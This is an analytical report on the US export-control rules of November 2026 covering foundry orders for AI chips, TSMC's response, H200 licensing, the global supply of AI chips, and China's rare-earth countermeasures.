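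The Taiwanese company can vouch for its own chips if it meets the conditions for authorized status. If it does not want to share the information that status requires, it can still use a transistor count for a small chip. A company with a mainland Chinese parent would have neither option, even if all its engineers worked in Taiwan.

The Israeli start-up is the hardest case. Israel is in group D:4, but it is also in A:6, and the ordinary licence requirement for AI chips exempts A:6. National Law Review describes the new limit on transistor counts as covering all of D:4 and mentions no exemption for A:6. But BIS's summary of the rule refers to designers in "destinations which face a license requirement" for AI chips, and Israel is not one of those.

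Without an exemption, a Tel Aviv start-up that lacks approved status needs a licence even for a small 16nm camera chip. With an exemption, its packaging company can still clear the camera chip, and the start-up needs a licence only for a chip that exceeds the transistor limit or the performance thresholds. The start-up cannot be authorized in either case, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips who are not already approved.

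Under the January 2025 rule, a packaging company could easily clear the 2025 processor from Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, because the chip is well below the transistor limit. TSMC must now presume that a new order for the same chip is for a data-centre accelerator, and no measurement by Xiaomi or the packaging company can overturn that presumption.

Xiaomi can still buy processors from MediaTek, an approved designer that can vouch for its chips even if TSMC makes them on the same production line. Chinese phone makers can therefore no longer have their own designs made, but they can still buy advanced phone chips. This protects phone production but weakens the case for including phone chips in the rule, because a phone processor under the performance limits is no more useful for training AI models when Xiaomi designs it than when MediaTek does. BIS may have decided that it could not reliably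 tell ordinary small chips from accelerators divided into several packages.

The Singapore subsidiary fails on both location and ownership. Its Chinese parent alone would have made it fail, but owners can hide behind intermediaries, and a foundry may not find them. The designer's location is easier to check. A Singapore front company that conceals its owner still cannot use a transistor count, and neither can honest local start-ups.

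A front company could move to another country. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may impose import restrictions or tighter export rules on them. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the licence requirement for AI chips. If the foundry provisions follow that list, as BIS's summary suggests, designers in any added country would also no longer be able to rely on the transistor count.

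### What the foundries stopped

TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16nm and below unless the customer obtains a US export licence, according to two people quoted by The Straits Times. In its only public comment, on 20 November, the company said it knew of the new regulations and would comply with them as applicable. Chinese designers can generally still order chips at 28nm and 40nm if the chips do not use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging.

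The limits on memory and packaging appear to go beyond the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28nm chips. TSMC may be trying to avoid other controls, since HBM going to China has needed its own licence since December 2024. Advanced packaging would also let a customer combine a 28nm die from TSMC with a more powerful one from SMIC.

TSMC's guidance requires closer checks on where customers operate and on their parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. The checks also apply to orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including those in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. TSMC seems to expect some Chinese customers to try ordering from countries where a designer can still be authorized.

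Less is known about Samsung. The Financial Times report, as summarised by The Straits Times, says that Samsung suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, but not how many or at which process nodes. In AI chips, the change may affect Samsung more than TSMC, because the 2024 letter had already cut most openly Chinese accelerators from TSMC's orders. South Korean packaging companies may lose work too. 이 names Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semiconductor and Steco as the approved OSATs alongside Samsung, and none of them can now clear chips for designers in China or South-East Asia by counting transistors.

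According to Tom's Hardware, Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held several shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied. Nikkei's source expected delays for chip developers worldwide, particularly Asian start-ups, and mentioned phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) noted that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that the report did not include the number of shipments or the length of the delay.

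Such a pause would make sense even under a narrow reading of the rule. The rule took effect three days after its release for public inspection, and TSMC had to check the location and ultimate parent of every designer that relied on transistor counts. A Japanese customer should be able to resume shipments once TSMC has finished checking, but a Malaysian one without approved status would need a licence. However, Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions* reports a more relaxed view from SkyeChip, a Malaysian designer, so the rule may affect the region's chip companies unevenly.

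BIS gave companies little time to complete existing orders. Shipments en route on 19 November can continue under the old rules if they arrive by 19 December. In 2020, foundries had four months to finish and ship Huawei chips already in production. An advanced chip takes months to make, so a Chinese designer with wafers partway through TSMC's fab in November may have paid for chips it cannot receive without a licence.

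### Renting chips instead of making them

The rest of the rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot have their own accelerators made abroad from renting time on Nvidia's. It requires a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s or, by the calculation in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), five racks of Blackwells. Sellers have to find out whom the data centre serves, and data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt if the supplier reports them to BIS. BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. WilmerHale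 doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to let it regulate remote access. This objection applies less to the foundry provisions, because they control shipments of physical chips.

### When authorized status runs out

Designers that have not applied for approved status will lose authorized status after 31 December 2026, unless BIS extends the deadline again. The extension that BIS (2026) issued in April lets those that apply in time remain authorized for 180 days. They must also keep meeting the original conditions for that status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

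The November rule makes missing this deadline more costly. Suppose a Taiwanese designer of network chips does not apply. From January it can no longer vouch for its own products, but it can still use transistor counts. The limit for packages without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027, so at 5nm the quick estimate would clear a die of up to about

35,000 million ÷ 138 million per mm² ≈ 254 mm²

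The packaging company could count the transistors in a larger die more exactly. If the count was still over the limit, TSMC would have to presume that the network chip was an AI accelerator. It would then need a licence to send the chip even to a packaging plant in Taiwan. In practice, it did not need one before 19 November.

The deadline could also create a queue, because many authorized designers will need approval at about the same time as companies in Israel, Malaysia and Singapore that have just lost other options. The Taiwanese applicants can keep working while they wait, at least for a while, but designers headquartered in the other three countries cannot because they were never eligible for authorized status. A slow review would therefore hurt those designers first.

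BIS has a good reason not to extend the deadline indefinitely. Until the deadline passes, only the foundry checks whether an authorized designer is a front for a Chinese group. From January, US officials would check too, although the designer could use its authorized status for up to 180 days while they reviewed its application.

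## How the restrictions have changed the world supply of AI chips

When TSMC held back shipments to Chinese designers in November 2026, its other customers already wanted more chips than it could make. During such a shortage, restrictions on foundries mostly change who gets AI chips and have much less effect on how many the foundries make.

### TSMC's revenue by region

TSMC sorts its revenue by the country where each customer is headquartered. The table's figures come from TSMC's annual reports, including the *2022 Annual Report*, from TelecomLead's *TSMC Delivers Record 2025 Revenue and Profit* for 2025, and from the investment research firm Dolphin Research for the second quarter of 2026. The last column is China's share multiplied by total revenue.

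| Period | North America | China | Total revenue | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60% | 20% | $34.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2020 | 62% | 17% | $45.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| 2021 | 65% | 10% | $56.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 2022 | 68% | 11% | $75.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2023 | 68% | 12% | $69.3 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2024 | 70% | 11% | $90.1 billion | $9.9 billion |
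| 2025 | 75% | 9% | $122.4 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 78% | 6% | $40.2 billion | $2.4 billion |

The loss of Huawei's business more than explains the fall in China's share of TSMC's revenue between 2019 and 2021. TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, widely understood to be Huawei, accounted for 14% of TSMC's revenue. That business was gone by 2021, but China's share had fallen by only 10 percentage points, so other Chinese customers must have increased their spending, from about $2 billion to nearly $6 billion.

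Since 2021 China's share of TSMC's revenue has fallen for a different reason. Chinese customers spent about 60% more in the second quarter of 2026 than in an average quarter of 2021, but TSMC's total revenue nearly tripled, mostly because of American companies' AI chips. If China had kept its 2021 share, its customers would have spent about $4.2 billion that quarter instead of $2.4 billion.

The American rules could account for much of this $1.8 billion gap, because they kept Chinese designers out of the fastest-growing part of TSMC's business. But without the rules, Chinese companies would also have bought more chips from Nvidia, whose orders TSMC counts as North American. The regional figures therefore show where the designers are but give little information about who uses the chips.

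TSMC's potential losses from the November 2026 rule are limited because Chinese customers brought in 6% of its revenue before the rule and can still order most 28nm and 40nm chips.

### Why a refused order does not leave a fab idle

TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the gap between demand and supply was very large. A foundry in this position has other customers waiting, so if it refuses an order, it can give the wafers to the next customer. It loses some time if that customer's masks and designs are not ready, but it does not lose the revenue.

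A cancelled 7nm order from a Chinese designer can free some capacity for chips made on newer nodes, because TSMC shifts work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines and is converting 5nm machines to 3nm production.

The November rule applies to everything at 16nm and below, and TSMC may find it harder to replace a Chinese customer's order for a 16nm camera chip than one for a 5nm processor. Wei said in July that demand for many ordinary chips on mature processes was "not that strong". The 16nm and 20nm processes together brought in 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026).

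Spare wafers also do not automatically become AI accelerators, which need packaging and memory as well. For a chip like Blackwell, with two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the number that the industry can finish is the smallest of three quantities:

accelerators = min(dies ÷ 2, packaging slots, HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose the industry has enough dies for 1.2 million accelerators, memory for 1.1 million and packaging for 1 million. It can finish only 1 million because packaging is the limit. If TSMC refuses an order for a Chinese phone processor and uses the wafers for more accelerator dies, the total is still 1 million, but if it refuses an order for a Chinese accelerator that needed the same packaging, more accelerators can be finished for other customers.

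Packaging was the tightest of the three for much of 2026. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. By October, however, according to NOWnews, he was saying that TSMC did not intend to give up any business, although demand for its CoWoS packaging still exceeded capacity after large yearly expansions. TSMC has set aside 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget for packaging, testing, mask making and other items, and 70% to 80% for advanced processes.

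HBM is also scarce. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all the memory it would make in 2026, and Micron said in December that customers had committed to buy its entire 2026 supply of HBM. Shortages have given memory makers very high profits, and in July Wei cited one company's gross margin of 86%.

NOWnews reports that TSMC expects its 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027, and that new 3nm fabs in Tainan will start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but would not rule out a dip before then. He also doubts some of the orders. He said each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but their accounts do not make sense when taken together, so TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

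TSMC's customers now pay much more per wafer. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 reached $46.72 billion, up 41.2% in a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. It shipped 4.476 million wafers in that quarter (Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026)), compared with 4.085 million a year earlier. Revenue per wafer was then

- third quarter of 2025: $33.1 billion ÷ 4.085 million ≈ $8,100
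- third quarter of 2026: $46.7 billion ÷ 4.476 million ≈ $10,400.

That is a rise of 29%, though not all of it comes from price increases. The 2nm and 3nm processes brought in 41% of revenue in the later quarter, and those wafers cost more to make. Some of the revenue also comes from packaging.

The export controls probably contributed little to this rise, because they reduced the number of competing buyers. In China, however, they have raised the price of computing power. A Chinese buyer who has to buy Huawei's Ascend 950DT instead of Nvidia's B300 pays around six times as much for the same rated 4-bit computing power.

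### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

The US rule that reopened the Chinese market to some of Nvidia's chips draws on the idea that foundry capacity is scarce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, provided they were already on sale in the United States. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

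BIS had presumed denial for licences to send such chips to China. It now decides case by case, if the exporter certifies several things:

- American customers will not wait longer for any of the exporter's advanced chips because of the sale, allowing for normal lead times.
- The exporter will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.
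- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power, in chips of that model, as American customers have.
- The buyer is not a military user, screens its own customers and keeps the chips secure.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The rule applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to licence applications to send the chips to China directly from Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in another country. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips to the United States first and pay the 25% tariff.

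The limit of one half is more generous than it looks, because it is based on all shipments to American customers since the model went on sale. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024. If American customers have received a million since then, Nvidia can send 500,000 to China, even if Americans now buy only newer chips.

The certificate on foundry capacity is much stricter if BIS reads it literally. TSMC makes the H200 on a 4nm-class process, the same family it uses for Blackwell. While that family is sold out, nearly every wafer for a Chinese H200 could have made a chip for an American customer. This is true even if Nvidia has moved its newest designs to 3nm, because TSMC can convert its 5nm machines to 3nm production. An exporter could honestly certify chips it already had in stock. It could also certify wafers that would otherwise have gone to customers in Europe or Asia, since the rule protects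 only users in the United States, but other new production would be harder to justify.

BIS says it will check certificates by whatever methods it considers appropriate. To check this certificate, it would need TSMC's production schedule and would have to judge what TSMC would have made from each wafer if Nvidia had not ordered H200s. BIS can check the volume limit with shipment records alone, so the limit is the more useful protection for American buyers.

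### How the rule has worked

Washington was slow to approve sales of Nvidia's H200, and Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Chinese authorities approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* says Beijing told companies to pause and then limited purchases to "special circumstances". In February a US Commerce official told a House committee that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any sales.

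Nvidia received its first licence, for a small number of chips, later that month. In March its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had licences and orders for many Chinese customers and was restarting production of the H200, which it had mostly stopped making in favour of Blackwell. By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, or about 750,000 in total, but none had arrived (ARY News' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that China's government wanted its companies to spend their money on domestic chips.

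Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026). On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping them, but did not give a reason. According to Reuters reports summarised in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

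The sales figure is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, while the reported 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Unless the reported stock is too high, most of it must have been sold in earlier quarters or not yet been counted as sold.

If the estimate of 600,000 H200s in warehouses is right, those chips used a lot of scarce manufacturing capacity. At an estimated 29 good dies per wafer, which assumes a large chip and a low defect rate, they needed about 20,700 wafers, or roughly a month of output at the size TSMC first planned for its Arizona fab. Each H200 also uses six stacks of HBM. The same number of dies would be enough for 300,000 Blackwells, and the same amount of memory for 450,000. Nvidia is expected to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, so the stock is equivalent to roughly 5% to 8% of a year's production,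 less whatever Nvidia held before the rule.

The chips would matter more to China. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the stock equals 600,000 H100 equivalents, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total production in 2026. Beijing is giving up a large amount of computing power to protect the market for domestic chips, though it may still let some of the H200s in.

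### How the world's AI computing is divided

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates national shares of computing power from data on 500 AI supercomputers. By March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the sample and China about 15%. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which were once important in supercomputing, had very small shares.

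The sample covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total. Chinese companies have become more secretive about their systems since the controls began, so the estimate of China's share could be too low. American cloud companies do not publish every cluster either, which could make it too high. The estimate is good enough to show a large American lead, but a figure of 15% could easily be off by several percentage points.

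It also counts machines by location. A data centre in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips counts as Malaysian, even if ByteDance rents all of it. China therefore uses a larger share of computing power than it hosts, and the November 2026 limits on remote access are an attempt to reduce that difference.

China's share of new AI chip production is smaller than its share of the computing power already installed. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2026, Chinese designers together produce less than 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Without imports, smuggling or renting computing power abroad, China's share of the world's AI computing would fall each year as other countries installed new chips.

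Chinese companies would be short of AI chips even if TSMC accepted their orders, because the United States also restricts HBM and finished accelerators. But access to TSMC would let Huawei and other Chinese designers avoid SMIC's low yields and small capacity. The 2 million or more TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo provided a large part of its output for two years, which suggests how much regular access would help.

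### What the controls have cost American suppliers

Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95% of China's market for advanced AI chips, and China brought in 13% of the company's revenue, according to ARY News. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said its share is now effectively zero. When the US government began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments and could not ship $2.5 billion of orders that quarter.

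The most careful study of such losses is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses supply-chain records to identify American companies that were selling to Chinese customers when the United States put those customers under export controls, and compares them with similar companies that had no such customers.

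The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% more than expected in the weeks around an announcement. The suppliers lost $130 billion of market value in total, or about $857 million each on average. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some not under any controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

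The comparison with similar companies makes these results fairly convincing for the period studied. But the study covers listings of particular Chinese customers across many technologies, and most of its evidence predates the AI boom. A company with surplus product loses revenue when it loses a customer. Nvidia in 2026 has too few chips to meet demand, so it may be able to sell them to other customers instead.

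An earlier forecast, made in 2020 by Antonio Varas and Raj Varadarajan of the Boston Consulting Group, was gloomier. It modelled what would happen if American chip companies lost Chinese customers to foreign competitors and then had less to spend on research. They estimated that the companies would lose 8 percentage points of world market share and 16% of their revenue within three to five years if the restrictions of that time stayed in place, and 18 points and 37% if all sales to China were banned. According to the American industry association, the US share was still about half in 2024, much as in 2018. Demand for AI chips, which the forecast did not allow for, outweighed any loss in China. Without that demand, American companies might well have lost market share.

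The same disagreement has come up over the November rule. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the investment bank Jefferies expected the limits on data centres to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Kress said they would not affect total revenue because other customers were waiting. Both could be right, since Jefferies was counting the customers Nvidia might lose, while Kress was counting all the chips it could sell. Kress's answer depends on chips staying scarce. If demand dips before 2030, Nvidia will need the Chinese customers it can do without today, and some of them will by then have moved their software to Huawei's chips.

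### What a halt in Taiwan would cost

The restrictions on customers have also not made the world less dependent on Taiwan. Estimates of what a halt in production there would cost range from hundreds of billions of dollars to $10 trillion, because they cover different events and losses.

| Estimate | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021 | Taiwan's foundries stop for a year | $490 billion of lost revenue for electronics makers |
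| Rhodium Group, 2022 | A blockade stops Taiwan's trade | Over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| US International Trade Commission staff, 2023 | A large disruption to chipmaking in Taiwan | Logic chips up to 59% dearer for American manufacturers |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A blockade | 5% of world output in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | A war that involves the United States | About $10 trillion, or 10% of world output |

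The first estimate covers only the chip shortage. Rhodium's is also mostly about chips, with $1.6 trillion coming from companies that could not make their products, but it leaves out sanctions, government responses and knock-on effects. Bloomberg's $10 trillion is a reasonable estimate of the cost of a war, but it is misleading as an estimate of the value of Taiwan's fabs because it includes a collapse of trade with China and a shock to financial markets. Much of the $10 trillion would be lost even if all the chip fabs were elsewhere.

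The estimates based on revenue probably overstate the loss to the economy. A carmaker that cannot sell a $40,000 car for lack of a $5 chip loses $40,000 of revenue, but the economy loses less because the carmaker has not used the steel and labour that would have gone into the car. Companies would also put scarce chips first into the products where they are worth most.

On the other hand, all of them predate most of the growth in AI. TSMC earned more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2020. A halt today would stop nearly all production of new accelerators and disrupt the hundreds of billions of dollars of data-centre construction that depends on them. Chips already installed would keep working, so AI companies could continue to run their models, but they would have to divide a fixed amount of computing power among a growing number of users.

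### How far fabs abroad would help

For now, TSMC's overseas fabs would help very little. TSMC puts its total capacity in 2025 at more than 17 million wafers, counted as 12-inch ones. If the Arizona fab processes the 20,000 a month in its original plan, it accounts for

240,000 ÷ 17 million ≈ 1.4%

Its share of advanced capacity is larger, but if Taiwan's packaging plants closed, its dies could not be made into Blackwell chips unless Intel packaged some of them, which would first take months of redesign and testing.

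TSMC is still building most of its new fabs in Taiwan, which has 13 of the 20 under construction, according to Hardwareluxx. New capacity abroad reduces Taiwan's share of chip production only if it grows faster than capacity in Taiwan.

By 2030, the United States could be better placed to make AI chips than its share of chipmaking capacity suggests. It may have about 15% of combined American and Taiwanese capacity at 5nm and below, and the leading American designers' AI chips needed only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. In an emergency, the American government could prioritize AI chips over phones and PCs and give them most of the wafers made in Arizona. That might be enough to make accelerators at about the rate of 2024 and 2025, if the planned packaging plants were open and HBM still arrived from South Korea. Demand in 2030 should be many times higher, so this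 output would fall far short of it.

The 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan entirely would take at least three years and $350 billion. Both figures now look low. TSMC alone plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, and Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years. The overseas fabs are better seen as a way to keep the most important chips coming during a crisis than as a substitute for Taiwan.

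### China's rare-earth controls

China can also disrupt advanced chipmaking, because it dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and of several other minerals that chipmakers and their suppliers use. An AI processor contains hardly any of these materials. Fabs use rare earths mainly in their equipment, such as the magnets that move a wafer precisely in a lithography machine and the yttrium coatings that protect etching chambers. Gallium and germanium, two of the other minerals, go into power, radio and optical components.

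In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium, and magnets made from them to any country.

The third set, announced on 9 October 2025, went much further and closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made goods. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of it, or if it was made with Chinese rare-earth technology, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. The usual American threshold for US content is 25%. China's commerce ministry said it would decide case by case whether to license materials for logic chips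 at 14nm or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment to make or test either. That would have given Beijing a say in supplies to almost every fab that makes AI chips.

China never enforced most of the October controls. It suspended them for a year after Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea at the end of that month, and also paused its ban on gallium and germanium. In return, the United States reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended Entity List restrictions to foreign subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies (Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025)). That rule would have stopped listed Chinese companies from ordering chips and tools through new subsidiaries. The delay is good evidence that China's control of minerals can limit American export policy, even without causing a shortage at any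 fab.

The controls do not appear to have reduced the output of AI chips so far. TSMC shipped about 10% more wafers in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Fabs need small amounts of important materials and keep stocks of them. A long interruption in supply would probably hurt toolmakers first, by delaying new machines, and then fabs that needed replacement parts.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. On 24 November it extended its pause on the mineral ban to 27 January 2027 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The licence requirements of April 2025 and a ban on exports to American military users are still in force.

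The second extension came five days after the new American foundry rule took effect, when Beijing had already promised countermeasures. China's government evidently preferred to keep its mineral controls in reserve while it negotiated. The two countries' trade truce and the pause on the October controls both expire on 10 January, and Xi was due to meet Trump again in Miami in December.
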